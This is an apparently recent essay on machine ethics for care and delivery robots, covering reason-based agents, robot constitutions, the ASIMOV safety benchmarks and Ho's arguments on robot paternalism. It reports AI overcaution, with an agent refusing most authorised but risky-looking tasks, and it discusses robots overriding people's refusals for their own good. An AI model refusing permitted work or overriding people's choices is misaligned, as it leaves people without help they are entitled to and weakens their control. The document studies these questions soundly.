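Chance events cause trouble for the reason-based robot too. In another test, Dargasz started every run with the conflict at the bridge. A collision now had a 50% chance of pushing the person into the water, and anyone in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. Over 1,000 runs, the robot pushed 456 people in and made 761 rescues. If waiting one step would have cleared the bridge, as before, then waiting would have prevented all 456 pushes but lost about 76 rescues, roughly a tenth of the total.

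With a 30% chance of drowning at each step, the robot still followed the same ranking, but it made only 413 rescues and pushed 450 people. Dargasz sees an advantage in a fixed ranking, since a small change in the odds, such as from 10% to 11%, should not suddenly reverse a robot's moral priorities. A robot trained on rewards might switch after such a change without anyone intending it. But a robot that ignores the odds will not switch when it should, and Dargasz acknowledges that the results at 30% could make people resent the ranking.

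The thesis calls this neglect of consequences and their probabilities a major limitation. One proposal is to add rules that set the ranking according to the robot's predictions. Wait comes first if the robot can avoid pushing anyone and still have a good enough chance of a rescue. Otherwise, Rescue comes first. Dargasz wants the judge, not the programmer, to decide what counts as good enough.

A simpler repair is to reword the obligation. Rescue requires the robot to reach the person as quickly as possible, so even one step of waiting violates it. An obligation to reach them before they drown would often allow waiting, but it would not cover someone who can't climb out and is in no danger of drowning. Dargasz therefore suggests having both rules, with "before they drown" ranked above Wait and "as quickly as possible" below it. The robot would still have to estimate how much time is left,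 so this repair also requires prediction.

### Knowing a reason and acting on it

The ranking carried over to new worlds better than the skills needed to act on it. In a world with two bridges, Dargasz had the person fall in from one of the bridges instead of from the shore. The reason-based robot kept heading for the old spot and made 99 rescues in the 396 runs in which someone was in the water. The multi-objective robot did worse, with 61 rescues in 791 such runs. To adapt the reason-based robot, Dargasz had to replace only its rescue network, while the multi-objective robot needed a new moral weight and complete retraining.

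Replacing one part is not always enough. When a person stood permanently on one of two bridges, a robot trained without the shield learned to cross that bridge because the route was shorter. Once Dargasz switched the shield on, the robot kept trying to enter the blocked bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 runs. A robot trained with the shield on used the other bridge and delivered every parcel. Dargasz then moved the person to that other bridge, and this robot pushed people 438 times in 1,000 runs without detecting any conflict. The network that predicts pushes had been trained without examples of a person there. A robot with the right rule can therefore still break it if it does not recognise which moves the rule forbids.

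The design handled a larger world of nine by nine squares, with three bridges and four people. The robot delivered all 1,000 parcels and made 568 rescues in the 577 runs with someone in the water. Its 40 pushes again matched the number of conflicts it detected. Rodriguez-Soto's method had not finished calculating a moral weight for that world after two hours.

The robot still needs rewards to learn how to carry out a rescue, and these bring back some of the problems that reasons were meant to avoid. A reward for each rescue could teach it to push people into the water so that it can pull them out. Dargasz instead gives a reward only when nobody is left in the water. As written, the formula would also reward the robot when the last person drowns, because the simulation removes drowned people from the map. The rescue figures suggest that the actual program does not do this.

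### Dependence on the judge

The robot learns which reasons matter from a judge who corrects it, so its reasons can only be as good as the judge's. Dargasz suggests involving ethicists and giving the robot some widely accepted reasons to start with, and warns against simply following public opinion. The thesis does not settle who should have the authority to correct a robot that many people will meet.

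A good judge can still misdiagnose a mistake. Dargasz's judge expected the robot to stay off an occupied bridge and to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the networks had learned only to avoid actually pushing anyone and to rescue the nearest person first. The judge therefore kept issuing corrections after the robot had learned the intended rules and ranking. The robot ignored these corrections, which a human judge might reasonably interpret as a failure to respond to feedback.

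The judge also can't teach the robot a reason it has no label for. If nobody has given Lena a way to detect that Mrs M.'s mind is clouded, corrections can't teach it that her refusal counts for less when she has a fever. The designers therefore have to decide which facts might matter before the judge can teach the robot which of them do.

### Beyond the bridge

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to AI agents of almost any design. One module works out which types of action are permissible, a second contains the original agent and chooses among them, and a third blocks any choice that does not conform. When an adviser objects to an action, the first module checks whether the fault was in the reasoning or its execution, which Dargasz's judge could not do. Prototypes exist for reinforcement learning and for language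 models, but there is no systematic evaluation yet.

One example is an imaginary AI therapist with two rules, to protect private information and, with higher priority, to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private, so the therapist does nothing. Its adviser objects that it should have reported the risk, and the therapist adds a rule to report foreseeable harm, ranked above privacy. Then the patient sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The first message included no such request, so the correction did not rank reporting harm against following the patient's wishes. The therapist may therefore either report the risk or respect the request.

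Baum and colleagues' robot would choose at random, but Jahn and colleagues leave the choice to the original agent, which can estimate how likely the patient is to come to harm and whether intervening would work. This is better than a random choice when someone's life is at stake, and it takes consequences into account. But it leaves the hardest moral choices to the part of the system whose reasoning is most difficult to inspect, and the agent may make them in whatever way best serves its own task.

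## What changes when a language model decides for the robot?

The robot on the bridge can treat a drowning as a reason only because its simulator attaches the label "someone is drowning" to the scene. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can describe a scene without a fixed list of labels. It might infer from a video of Mrs M. flushed and muttering that she is feverish and confused, even though nobody programmed it to check for confusion. It can also apply norms that designers write in ordinary English.

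### Where a verdict can enter

Several current robots divide the work between two models. In Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released on July 30, 2026, a reasoning model takes the user's instruction, observes the room and plans the steps. A vision-language-action model turns words and images into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) gives the example of Apollo 2, a humanoid. When told to put a watering can into a green bin on a low shelf, it can walk to the table, pick up the can and carry it to the bin.

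Hansen and Xu (2026) write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the reasoning model calls the action model as a tool, much as it calls Google Search. Google DeepMind kept this arrangement when it released a newer action model in November 2026. In a pilot at Mercedes-Benz, a reasoning model tracked the workflow while the new model controlled the robot's hands and arms (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026).

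A moral or safety verdict can enter this design at three points:

- Before planning, the reasoning model can refuse the instruction.
- During the task, it can hold back a call to the action model or stop the robot. Hansen and Xu report that it halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear.
- Just before the robot moves, a separate program can check the action model's output.

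The last check matters because a harmless instruction can produce a harmful movement. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a shield that predicts the path of the robot's gripper and whatever it is carrying, and compares that path with obstacles the camera has detected. The robot then performs only the safe part of the planned movement, or backs away if even the first action is unsafe. A robot has to touch a cup to pick it up, so a vision-language model works out from the instruction which object the robot is meant to touch, and the shield does not treat that object as an obstacle.

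If someone tells Lena to crush Mrs M.'s tablet into her yoghurt, a shield of this kind will not help, because the movements are the same as for a patient who has asked to take her tablet with food. Only a model that takes Mrs M.'s refusal into account can tell the two cases apart, so the verdict has to come from the reasoning model.

Lena could not properly use this model yet, because the terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibit users from relying on it for safety-critical work, including healthcare. Google DeepMind's page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* also describes the robots' ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

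### From Asimov's laws to robot constitutions

Isaac Asimov's three laws are the best-known rules for robots. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other laws.

For decades, engineers could do little with these laws because they are written in English, and someone would have had to define "harm" in terms a program could compute. Sermanet and colleagues explain that language models changed this because they can apply a sentence such as the first law to a new scene.

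That doesn't make the laws good. If Mrs M. will come to harm without her medicine, the first law forbids Lena from doing nothing. Mrs M.'s refusal counts at most as an order, which the first law overrides. Hiding the tablet in her yoghurt would satisfy all three laws.

Sermanet and colleagues also generate rules automatically. They use text and image generators to turn pictures of real scenes and hospitals' injury reports into situations in which a robot could do something undesirable. A model then writes rules to prevent that behavior, and a set of such rules is called a robot constitution.

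Rules written this way can be too blunt, so another automatic process amends them to add nuance. In Lena's case, a model might begin with "Do not give people medicine they have refused." Given Mrs M.'s fever, it might then add "If illness may have clouded the person's mind, call a nurse." Sermanet and colleagues report that amending rules can bring a model's answers closer to human preferences.

To apply a constitution, the model checks whether following the instruction in that situation would break any of the rules. If it would, the robot refuses. Under the amended rule, Lena should refuse to crush the tablet into the yoghurt, even though the rule doesn't mention crushing or yoghurt.

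Sermanet and colleagues compared constitutions of different lengths. A short constitution relies on general rules such as "Do not harm people", which apply almost everywhere but leave the model to work out what counts as harm. A rule against putting bleach in drinking glasses requires little interpretation, but a robot would need thousands of rules that specific.

### The first ASIMOV benchmark

To test constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of situations with questions about what a robot should do. The version they published in 2025 has 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. A typical question is whether an instruction is desirable in the situation. People voted on the answers, and a model's alignment rate is the share of questions on which its answer matches the vote.

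The highest alignment rate, 84.3%, came from a model using a generated constitution. Models scored lower with no constitution and with constitutions written by people. The second result is more surprising, but the generated rules may have had an advantage because they came from the same sorts of scenes and injury reports as the questions. People who write general rules for robots don't know what the test will emphasise.

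The best combination disagreed with people on nearly one question in six. Newer models would probably do better. But even a perfect score would show only that a model agrees with the voters, just as the Andersons could show only that their program agreed with an ethicist.

### Recognising danger and acting on it

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) replaced this benchmark with ASIMOV-2.0, which is much smaller, at 770 items, but has more reliable human answers. Many of the scenarios come from a US database of injuries treated at about 100 hospitals. One model turns each injury report into a scenario, and another criticises the draft.

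In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother immediately. The model answers four multiple-choice questions about the most likely injury, its severity, how the action would affect the risk, and how severe the likely injury would be after the action. Other items use generated videos of accidents, or images in which the model must point to objects that a robot with certain limits can handle.

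The table gives some of the results. They describe the leading models of September 2025, which several newer generations have since replaced.

| Part of ASIMOV-2.0 | Items | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury (text) | 319 | Identify the likely injury | 92.3% correct on average for three leading models |
| Injury (text) | 319 | Judge how an action affects the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
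| Video | 287 | Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Constraints (images) | 164 | Point only to objects the robot can safely handle | Violations at rates from 38.6% to 75% |

The models were better at recognising a danger than at judging how an action would affect it. They also did worse with videos than with text; GPT-5 was 40% less accurate at recognising risks in videos. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally scored lower than large ones. Jindal and colleagues found that all the models violated fewer constraints when they had more time to reason before answering, and that further training on examples of such reasoning produced models that beat all the others.

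Another benchmark, AgentSafe, builds on Asimov's laws and shows a similar gap. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that many of the agents tested on AgentSafe could perceive hazards but did not plan safely around them.

Later models have not closed this gap on real robots. In September 2026, Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three AI models controlled real two-armed robots and received instructions for five dangerous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If the trials were split evenly, each model attempted each task 20 times, so this model refused that task every time. Refusal counts do not measure how much harm the arms would have done, because a robot can fail at a task without refusing it. But a designer cannot assume that a model will refuse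 an obviously dangerous instruction.

### Refusing, stopping and asking

Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with Gemini Robotics 2 to test how a reasoning model supervises an action model. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it covers four abilities:

- refusing tasks that violate the robot's operating limits;
- intervening in an emergency, for example with a protective stop when a person comes too close;
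- keeping the action model away from tasks that are infeasible or too unfamiliar;
- asking a person for help when an instruction is ambiguous or the scene is uncertain.

Hansen and Xu report that the new reasoning model beats its predecessor and other leading models on two related tests, which measure whether a model follows safety instructions and whether it detects people nearby.

All four abilities are ways of holding back. That suits a factory robot arm, which can usually stop safely, but it is less suitable for a robot that has obligations to act. If Mrs M. is choking, a robot that stops because she has stumbled towards it acts wrongly. The videos in ASIMOV-2.0 come closer to testing such obligations, because a model that never intervenes will do badly on them.

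A test that counts only violations can reward doing nothing. In the constraints part of ASIMOV-2.0, a violation occurs when the model points to an object that the robot should not handle. A model that never pointed to anything would be useless, but its violation rate would be zero.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in AI agents that use software tools instead of robot bodies. GPT-5.5 behaved safely in 99.5% of tasks that looked routine but involved something it was not authorised to do. It completed only 28.7% of tasks that looked risky but were fully authorised. Both sets of tasks required similar skills, so the difference probably has more to do with how risky the tasks looked than with how hard they were. With the same tendency, Lena might refuse to bring Mrs M. her prescribed morphine and leave her in pain.

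### What the tests leave out

The ASIMOV benchmarks deal mainly with injuries, undesirable instructions, and when a robot should stop or ask for help, and much less with autonomy. Suppose we wrote up the case of the tablet in the yoghurt in the format of ASIMOV-2.0's injury questions. The likely injury would be whatever Mrs M.'s illness will do to her without the medicine, and the correct answer about the action's effect would be that it reduces the risk. A model could answer all four questions correctly without considering that she said no. The questions aren't at fault, since they are about harm, but facts about harm are only some of the reasons that bear on what Lena ought to do.

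Promises and fairness raise a similar problem. Suppose Lena has promised to read to Mrs M. at four, and at four Mrs M.'s visiting sister asks for help finding her glasses. Nobody is in danger, both requests are clear, and Lena can carry out either. None of the four abilities in ASIMOV-Agentic settles whether the promise takes priority, or whether the sister has waited long enough to deserve a turn. Lena could ask the two women, which would often be best. But the benchmark tests whether a robot asks when it is unsure about the scene or the instruction, and Lena is sure of both. To know that it should ask, it would have to recognise that two obligations conflict.

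Jindal and colleagues chose their data in a way that makes such conflicts less likely to appear. They had five people answer the questions about each injury scenario and each video, and removed items that drew too much disagreement. For the images, the team required at least 80% agreement. This makes sense for a question such as whether a box is too heavy for a robot, where disagreement usually means that the picture is unclear. But people may disagree about whether to override a refusal because the question is hard, even if the picture is clear. A benchmark that drops hard moral questions can still be useful, but a high score on it is weak evidence about how a robot will handle them.

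### Constitutions compared with explicit logic

A language model covers far more situations than a set of formal rules. Assadi and Inverardi had to specify how much a hat contributes to being dressed. A language model already encodes some information about clothing, fevers and refusals, and a designer can add a norm by writing a sentence.

A robot becomes less predictable when a language model decides for it. A program that uses Horty's default rules always reaches the same conclusions from the same facts and ranking, and Dennis and colleagues could prove how their robot would choose, given its predictions. Nobody can give a comparable proof for "do not harm people" when a language model decides what counts as harm. The model's answer can depend on how someone words the request. A constitution therefore provides explicit norms, but not the guarantees that Baum, Hermanns and Speith wanted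 from them.

It is less clear which design makes the reasons for a decision easier to inspect. Anyone who can read can check a constitution and object to a rule, but few patients could check a default theory. The model can also write out its reasoning before it acts, which Google DeepMind says makes its decisions more transparent. However, an inspector who reads the constitution and the reasoning still does not know whether either determined what the robot did. With a default theory, the inspector can find the rule in the program that produced the decision.

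Designers can combine a language model with explicit rules. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists Safety Chip, a system that checks a robot's proposed actions against explicit rules about what may happen and when, blocks any that violate them, and prompts the model to try again. For Lena, a vision-language model could judge whether Mrs M. has refused and whether her mind is clear, and default rules could determine what follows. If Lena then put the tablet away while Mrs M. was delirious, an inspector could find out whether the model had failed to detect the fever or the rules had failed to account for it. The proof would cover only the rules, though. If the model misread "not now" as "yes", Lena would give Mrs M. the tablet without breaking any rule.

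## Do the same moral reasons apply to robots and to humans?

Ho uses the term "equivalence thesis" for the claim that the same moral reasons are available to a human and a robot in the same circumstances, and argues that it is false. A designer who assumes the thesis might conclude that if a language model lets the robot Lena judge a situation as well as a good nurse does, Lena should do whatever a good nurse would do.

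Behaviourism makes it tempting to think that the same moral reasons apply to robots and to humans. A designer who thinks of moral agency in terms of feelings will notice that robots have none and allow for that in the design. A behaviourist, who thinks feelings don't matter to whether a robot is a moral agent, can easily make the mistake of thinking they don't matter to what it ought to do either. The moral Turing test encourages the same mistake, because it makes good humans the model for good robots.

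Ho uses paternalism, which is interfering with someone against their will for their own good, to test the thesis. Some philosophers expect robots to become better than people at acting morally. We might then learn morality from them, as Go players study AlphaGo's moves, and they might act as guardians, stopping us from doing wrong or hurting ourselves. Ho assumes that robot paternalism would sometimes be justified, and asks whether it would be as easy to justify as paternalism by humans.

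Ho has given stronger and weaker answers. In a talk called *Don't Save Me, Let Me Die!*, Ho argued that robots do wrong if they interfere with our autonomy, and that people could not psychologically accept such interference. *Reflection on the Moral Anthropomorphism of Robots* (2020) concludes only that robots' paternalist acts should be less permissible than ours. The 2021 article makes a still weaker claim, that humans have one reason for such acts that robots lack, and that other reasons can outweigh it.

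### Ho's argument

The argument of the 2021 article runs roughly as follows:

1. The robots in question are not persons and have no emotions.
2. Humans are by default participants in interpersonal relationships, in which they expect goodwill from one another and react with feelings such as gratitude and resentment.
3. Taking part in these relationships gives people reasons to feel and act in certain ways.
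4. Some of those reasons favour paternalist acts.
5. Robots that are not persons don't take part in these relationships by default, so they lack these reasons.
6. A human can therefore have a moral reason that a robot in the same circumstances lacks.

Ho assumes the first premise without trying to prove it. A robot that was a person would fall outside the argument, and Ho thinks it would be unwise to build one, since it ought to have human rights and we could not use it merely as a tool. The argument depends on whether the robot is a person, not on whether people see it as one, since many owners treat even their pets as persons.

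### Gratitude, resentment and reasons

The second premise comes from a debate about free will. Philosophers had long argued about whether blame makes sense if earlier causes determine everything people do. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, turned instead to how people react to one another in ordinary life. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. You will be grateful to someone who meant to help you, but not to someone whose plans happened to benefit you. Strawson uses the term "reactive attitudes" for attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which are responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show.

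We can also take an objective attitude to someone, which means seeing them as a case to manage, treat or avoid. We tend to do this with very young children and people with severe delusions, and sometimes with ordinary adults when involvement becomes a strain. The objective attitude can include fear or pity, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson writes of a person we see only in this way that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". He thinks nobody could sustain this attitude towards everyone, because involvement with other people is part of the framework of human life. Ho thinks the objective attitude is the only one that fits a robot.

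Ho relies on an interpretation by the philosopher Gary Watson to get from feelings to reasons. Watson says that sentiments such as resentment are ways of valuing things, and that to value something is to treat certain considerations as reasons. If we are committed to relationships in which people show one another goodwill, we thereby treat the fact that a stranger is hurt as a reason to feel and show concern.

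Other readings of Strawson would support Ho less well. McGeer (2014) interprets Strawson as partly a consequentialist. If resentment and gratitude are justified partly by their good effects, then whether to treat robots as participants would depend partly on the effects of doing so. Hieronymi (2024), in *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism*, defends Strawson against the charge that his view leads to an objectionable relativism. A similar worry applies to Ho. Strawson accepts that reactive attitudes take different forms in different cultures, so a society whose members grew up with robots might treat them as participants by default. Ho could reply that even in that society a robot would have no will for anyone to react to. But then the argument would depend much more on what robots are like than on what human society happens to be like.

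### Jane on the stairs

In Ho's simplest case, Jane falls on the stairs. She isn't badly hurt, but she is in pain and can't get up for a moment. Charlie, a stranger, sees this and walks away. Ho thinks Charlie had no obligation to help, since Jane could get up by herself, but did have a reason to show concern. Ho also thinks Jane has a reason to resent Charlie's indifference.

In a second version, Charlie comes over to help and Jane waves him away. Ho thinks Charlie might still offer a hand and say he is glad to help, although this goes against Jane's will. Pulling her up directly would be less appropriate. Ho calls the reason behind Charlie's offer human-relative, because humans have it simply as humans, or at least as humans capable of moral agency.

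Mary has a reason to make her obese son, James, lose weight, and his doctor, David, does not share that reason. The equivalence thesis can allow for this, since a robot can also have reasons that come from a particular relationship, such as Lena's assignment to Mrs M. A human-relative reason is different because every human has one towards every other human. Ho thinks ethicists overlooked such reasons because, while all moral agents were human, it made no practical difference whether a reason applied to every agent or only to every human.

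Ho argues that behaviourism can widen the class of moral agents and still allow that feelings provide reasons, against the objection that a behaviourist can't appeal to feelings. In his example, a disloyal husband who no longer loves his wife may have less reason than a loyal friend to interfere for her good. The husband's feelings affect his reasons, but nobody would say that he has stopped being a moral agent.

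### Tom and the robot

Tom is seriously ill, in great pain and determined to end his life. He lives in a society full of robots that are stronger and more agile than people, and they will stop him whatever he says. In another version, a passer-by called Rachel tries to talk him out of it, fails, and then stops him. Ho supposes that Rachel and the robot are both justified, but finds it less awful if Rachel stops him.

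Some made-up numbers show how a human-relative reason could matter. Suppose Tom's autonomy counts 5 against stopping him, his welfare counts 4 in favour, and Rachel's human-relative reason counts 2. Rachel may then stop him, by 6 to 5, but the robot may not, because it has only 4 on its side. If his welfare counted 7, both could stop him, but Rachel would still have more reason to. (This assumes that reasons add up.)

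Ho explains the difference by saying that Rachel acts out of care and the robot does not. Tom would naturally resent whoever stopped him. Resenting Rachel could relieve some of his anger, but resenting the robot would be pointless because it bears him neither goodwill nor ill will. *Robots to Blame?* supports this part of the argument by maintaining that blaming a robot does not meet the rational constraints on attitudes such as resentment.

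But Tom's feelings don't show that Rachel had an extra reason to stop him. Hieronymi's book *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* classes frustration and disappointment as objective attitudes. Tom can therefore be frustrated with the robot without making a mistake, as he could be with a locked door. If he suffers more because he has nobody to resent, that counts against sending a robot, but someone who accepts the equivalence thesis can take this suffering into account like any other harm.

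The comparison is also unfair because Tom cannot escape the robots, whereas Rachel happens to walk past. A society with human guards on every corner who stopped people like Tom would be awful too. To isolate the difference that interests Ho, we should compare Rachel with one robot that happens to roll past, and that contrast is much weaker.

Rachel's care cannot be the reason either, because care is a motive, and Charlie has a reason to show concern for Jane even though he feels none. The better argument for Ho's view is that people may expect goodwill from Charlie and Rachel but not from a machine. This would give Rachel a reason before she acted, regardless of how Tom felt afterwards.

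It is less clear which actions the human-relative reason supports. In Jane's case, it supports offering a hand and asking again. A passing robot would also have reason to offer a hand, because Jane is in pain, but it could not sincerely express concern. In Tom's case, then, the human-relative reason most clearly supports sitting down with him and listening. Ho also needs to claim that it supports holding him back by force.

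Goodwill could even be a reason against force. Some critics of paternalism think much of what is wrong with it is that it insults adults by treating them as unable to run their own lives. Rachel can insult Tom in this way, but a robot with no attitude towards him can't. If these critics are right, humans have an extra reason against paternalism as well as an extra reason for it. The equivalence thesis would still be false, but we could not conclude that human paternalism is easier to justify.

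Elder, in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, cites research suggesting that older people may prefer a robot's help with using the toilet and bathing, because it lets them feel more dignified. They want a helper that doesn't take part in human relationships, which is the trait that Ho thinks puts robots at a disadvantage.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) proposes a test for paternalism that doesn't depend on who interferes. Interference is justified when a person's conduct has departed from their own goals and values, and whoever interferes knows this. By this test, if Tom has thought his decision through and it fits his values, neither Rachel nor the robot may stop him. If Mrs M. refuses water only because of her fever, either a nurse or Lena may press her to drink. Lena might be better placed to do so than a stranger, having known Mrs M. for months. The test doesn't determine who should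 step in when several could, and Ho's argument is most useful on that question.

### The rescue in *I, Robot*

In the film *I, Robot*, the detective Del Spooner distrusts robots because one saved him instead of a girl called Sarah. The two were drowning after a car accident, and a passing robot could save only one of them. Spooner repeatedly told it to save Sarah, but it saved him because it calculated that he had a 45% chance of survival and she had 11%. Spooner says that "11% is more than enough", and that a human being would have known that.

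Ho accepts that the rescue was permissible and perhaps praiseworthy, but thinks Spooner's attitude can still be reasonable. If a human had saved him, Spooner could have blamed them for ignoring him. The rescuer could then have apologised, saying they meant no disrespect, and Spooner could have forgiven them. Strawson holds that asking forgiveness includes repudiating the attitude that one's action showed. A robot has no such attitude to repudiate, so nothing it does can resolve Spooner's grievance.

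Much of Spooner's complaint doesn't depend on whether the rescuer is a robot or a human. His chance of survival was 45% and Sarah's was 11%, so a robot that compared expected benefits would choose her only if it gave her life more than about 4.1 times the weight of his. People disagree about whether a child's life should count for that much more, and a designer could program either answer. The robot also ignored Spooner's willingness to give up his own chance. That is a reason for either a human or a robot to save Sarah, and a better program could have taken it into account.

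The rescue isn't clearly paternalistic, either. The robot went against Spooner's will, but it did so because he was more likely to survive, and it would have saved Sarah if the odds had been reversed. The remaining argument for human-relative reasons rests on the missing apology, which matters to Spooner's relations with whoever saved him but doesn't obviously give a human lifeguard more reason to choose him.

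### May a robot blame people?

Ho's other argument against the equivalence thesis concerns blame. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, you blame someone when you take their action to show something about them that impairs your relationship with them, and you see the relationship differently as a result. This explains why some blame is meddling. In Ho's example, Will and his wife, Lizzy, are arguing in a shopping mall about whether to buy something expensive. Kate, a stranger, tells Will to listen to his wife. Will can fairly say that it is none of her business, because the argument doesn't impair their relationship with her. But if they argue too loudly, they disrespect everyone nearby, and Kate may blame them for that.

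Ho thinks that a robot on an errand for its owner is always meddling if it tells a couple not to argue so loudly. The robot isn't a person, so the couple aren't disrespecting it by being loud, and they have no relationship with it to impair. Ho concludes that there is always a pro tanto reason against using robots to blame people.

Scanlon's account doesn't by itself exclude robots. He holds that all beings who can respond to reasons share a moral relationship, which is why you can blame a stranger who wrongs you. Whether a robot responds to reasons or only behaves as if it did is a question about its mind. According to *Personal relationships and blame*, Scanlon also considers accounts of blame based on reactive attitudes "too thin", because they leave out changes such as becoming less willing to deal with the wrongdoer. Lena could make that change by no longer taking instructions from a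 visitor who had tried to hide Mrs M.'s tablet in her yoghurt. To show that this isn't blame, Ho has to go back to Strawson and say that Lena has no relationship with the visitor.

Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, argue nearly the opposite, that a morally competent robot must be willing to rebuke people even when doing so is impolite. Part of their case is that a robot's failure to object can change people's moral judgments. In experiments they describe, participants read about or watched someone telling a robot to destroy a computer when there were two in the room. After the robot asked which one, participants thought it more permissible to destroy the computer than they had before.

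The rest of their case comes from Confucian ethics, in which a person's responsibilities depend on their roles. A good friend tells you when you are doing wrong, and Zhu and colleagues think a robot teammate should do the same. Elder notes that this may be controversial among Confucians, who also care about using the names of roles correctly. If a robot isn't a person, perhaps nobody should call it a friend.

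A robot can avoid condoning a wrong without blaming anyone. It can refuse and give a reason, as in "I won't destroy it, because it belongs to someone else." The robot in the mall could say that people nearby are trying to work. Neither remark implies that anyone has damaged a relationship with the robot, so Ho's objection doesn't apply, and both would probably achieve much of what Zhu and colleagues want. People may also listen more readily to a machine. Elder reports that students revised their essays more, and with less resentment, when they thought the comments came from an automated reader.

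Some people ask for a machine's moral judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which users kept asking an AI whether their spending, dating or drug use was acceptable. The AI told them what they "should" and "must" do, and they often adopted its standards without reasoning independently. It is hard to call this meddling, since Kate wouldn't be meddling if Will had asked for her opinion. The harm is that users stop judging for themselves, and a human adviser who gave verdicts this way could cause it too.

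### Objections and replies

One objection is that robots may be better suited to the task. A robot can enter a burning building and drag out someone who refuses to leave, at no risk to a human rescuer. Ho agrees that such reasons can outweigh a human-relative one, so that robot paternalism is sometimes easier to justify. But Ho replies that these reasons depend on the situation, just as only people who can swim have reason to jump in after a drowning child. Human-relative reasons are available to humans in general and to no robot, so they distinguish the two kinds of agent. This reply preserves Ho's claim that the thesis is false, but it also makes the human-relative reason only one consideration among many in any practical case, and Ho gives no way to tell how much it weighs.

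Another objection is that people form bonds with robots, as they do with pets. Ho replies that a relationship with a dog is closer to an interpersonal one, because dogs have emotions and can be loyal. Ho also compares a bond with a robot to adoption. Adoptive parents have reason to look after a child only once they have chosen to adopt, and a robot gets human-relative reasons only if somebody chooses to form a bond with it. Humans have these reasons towards one another from the start. Some people, like Spooner, will never choose to bond with a robot.

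Ho adds that owners who have approved of a relationship with a robot are willing to let it interfere, so its interference isn't paternalism. This doesn't follow, because people can agree to something in general and object when it happens. A contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* discusses an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. The contributor argues that a care robot should probably refuse, because the person has implicitly consented to some interference for the sake of their health, but that a robot which is there only to fetch and carry should bring the wine. A care robot that refuses is acting against the person's present will and for their good, which is paternalism on Ho's own definition. The implied consent is also weak, since Mrs M. may have accepted a robot that reminds her about tablets without agreeing that it can ration her wine.

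Critics could also say that robot paternalism doesn't exist, because robots act for the humans who design and deploy them. Ho agrees that thanks and resentment should go to those humans, but thinks it matters whether they act in person or send a robot. Suppose a father buys his daughter the best care robot available instead of looking after her himself. However lovingly the robot behaves, she can reasonably feel that he doesn't love her enough. This is convincing about the father, but she could feel the same if he had hired a nanny, so the example shows only that some acts lose part of their value when you delegate them. Showing that delegating to a robot is worse would take a further argument, perhaps that a nanny may come to love the child and a robot will not.

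The last objection is that a behaviourist about moral agency should be a behaviourist about attitudes too. On that view, a robot that behaves exactly as if it cared does care. Ho considers this controversial, and points out that if it were true, such robots would be persons and the argument would not apply to them. This reply is consistent, but the conclusion then depends on what makes something a person.

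### The robot's act and the decision to deploy it

Ho advises whoever is choosing between a human and a robot for a paternalist act to choose the human, other things equal. A hospital deciding between a night nurse and another robot therefore has a reason to hire the nurse. But when the robot is alone with Tom, nobody can send Rachel instead. Whether the robot should act paternalistically then depends on whether the other reasons are strong enough to justify the act without a human-relative one.

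Attributing all the relevant differences to the decision to deploy a robot doesn't quite save the equivalence thesis, because designers also decide how a deployed robot should act, and they may want to deny it a reason that they act on themselves. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, treats benefiting humanity as the company's own goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI bases this on the value of human autonomy and intellectual freedom, which doesn't require claiming that models lack feelings.

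Accountability is another reason to treat robots and humans differently. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects to comparing an AI with a trusted professional, because an AI has no licence to revoke and no liability for a bad decision. Lawmakers could partly fix this by making manufacturers liable, but they could not give a robot goodwill. For a designer today, the lack of accountability may still be the stronger reason for caution, because it applies even if one rejects everything Ho takes from Strawson.

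Guardian robots also raise the question of who decides what is good for the person. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define human flourishing, and leaves the question open. Rachel acts on one person's view of what is good for Tom, whereas a company that sells a million guardian robots imposes one view on a million households.

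### Being a robot as one more fact

Ho rejects the equivalence thesis but not behaviourism. A robot can be a moral agent in the behaviourist sense and still have different moral reasons from a human. Designers therefore can't work out what a robot may do just by asking what a good human may do, and even a robot that copied a good human perfectly could act wrongly.

Designers can deal with this by treating "the agent is a robot" as one more relevant fact. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, does something similar in setting out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave. Many people think it is fine to say you love a present you dislike, but the document says Claude should not tell even white lies, for reasons that come from Claude's position. Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others, and people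 will need to be able to rely on what capable AIs tell them.

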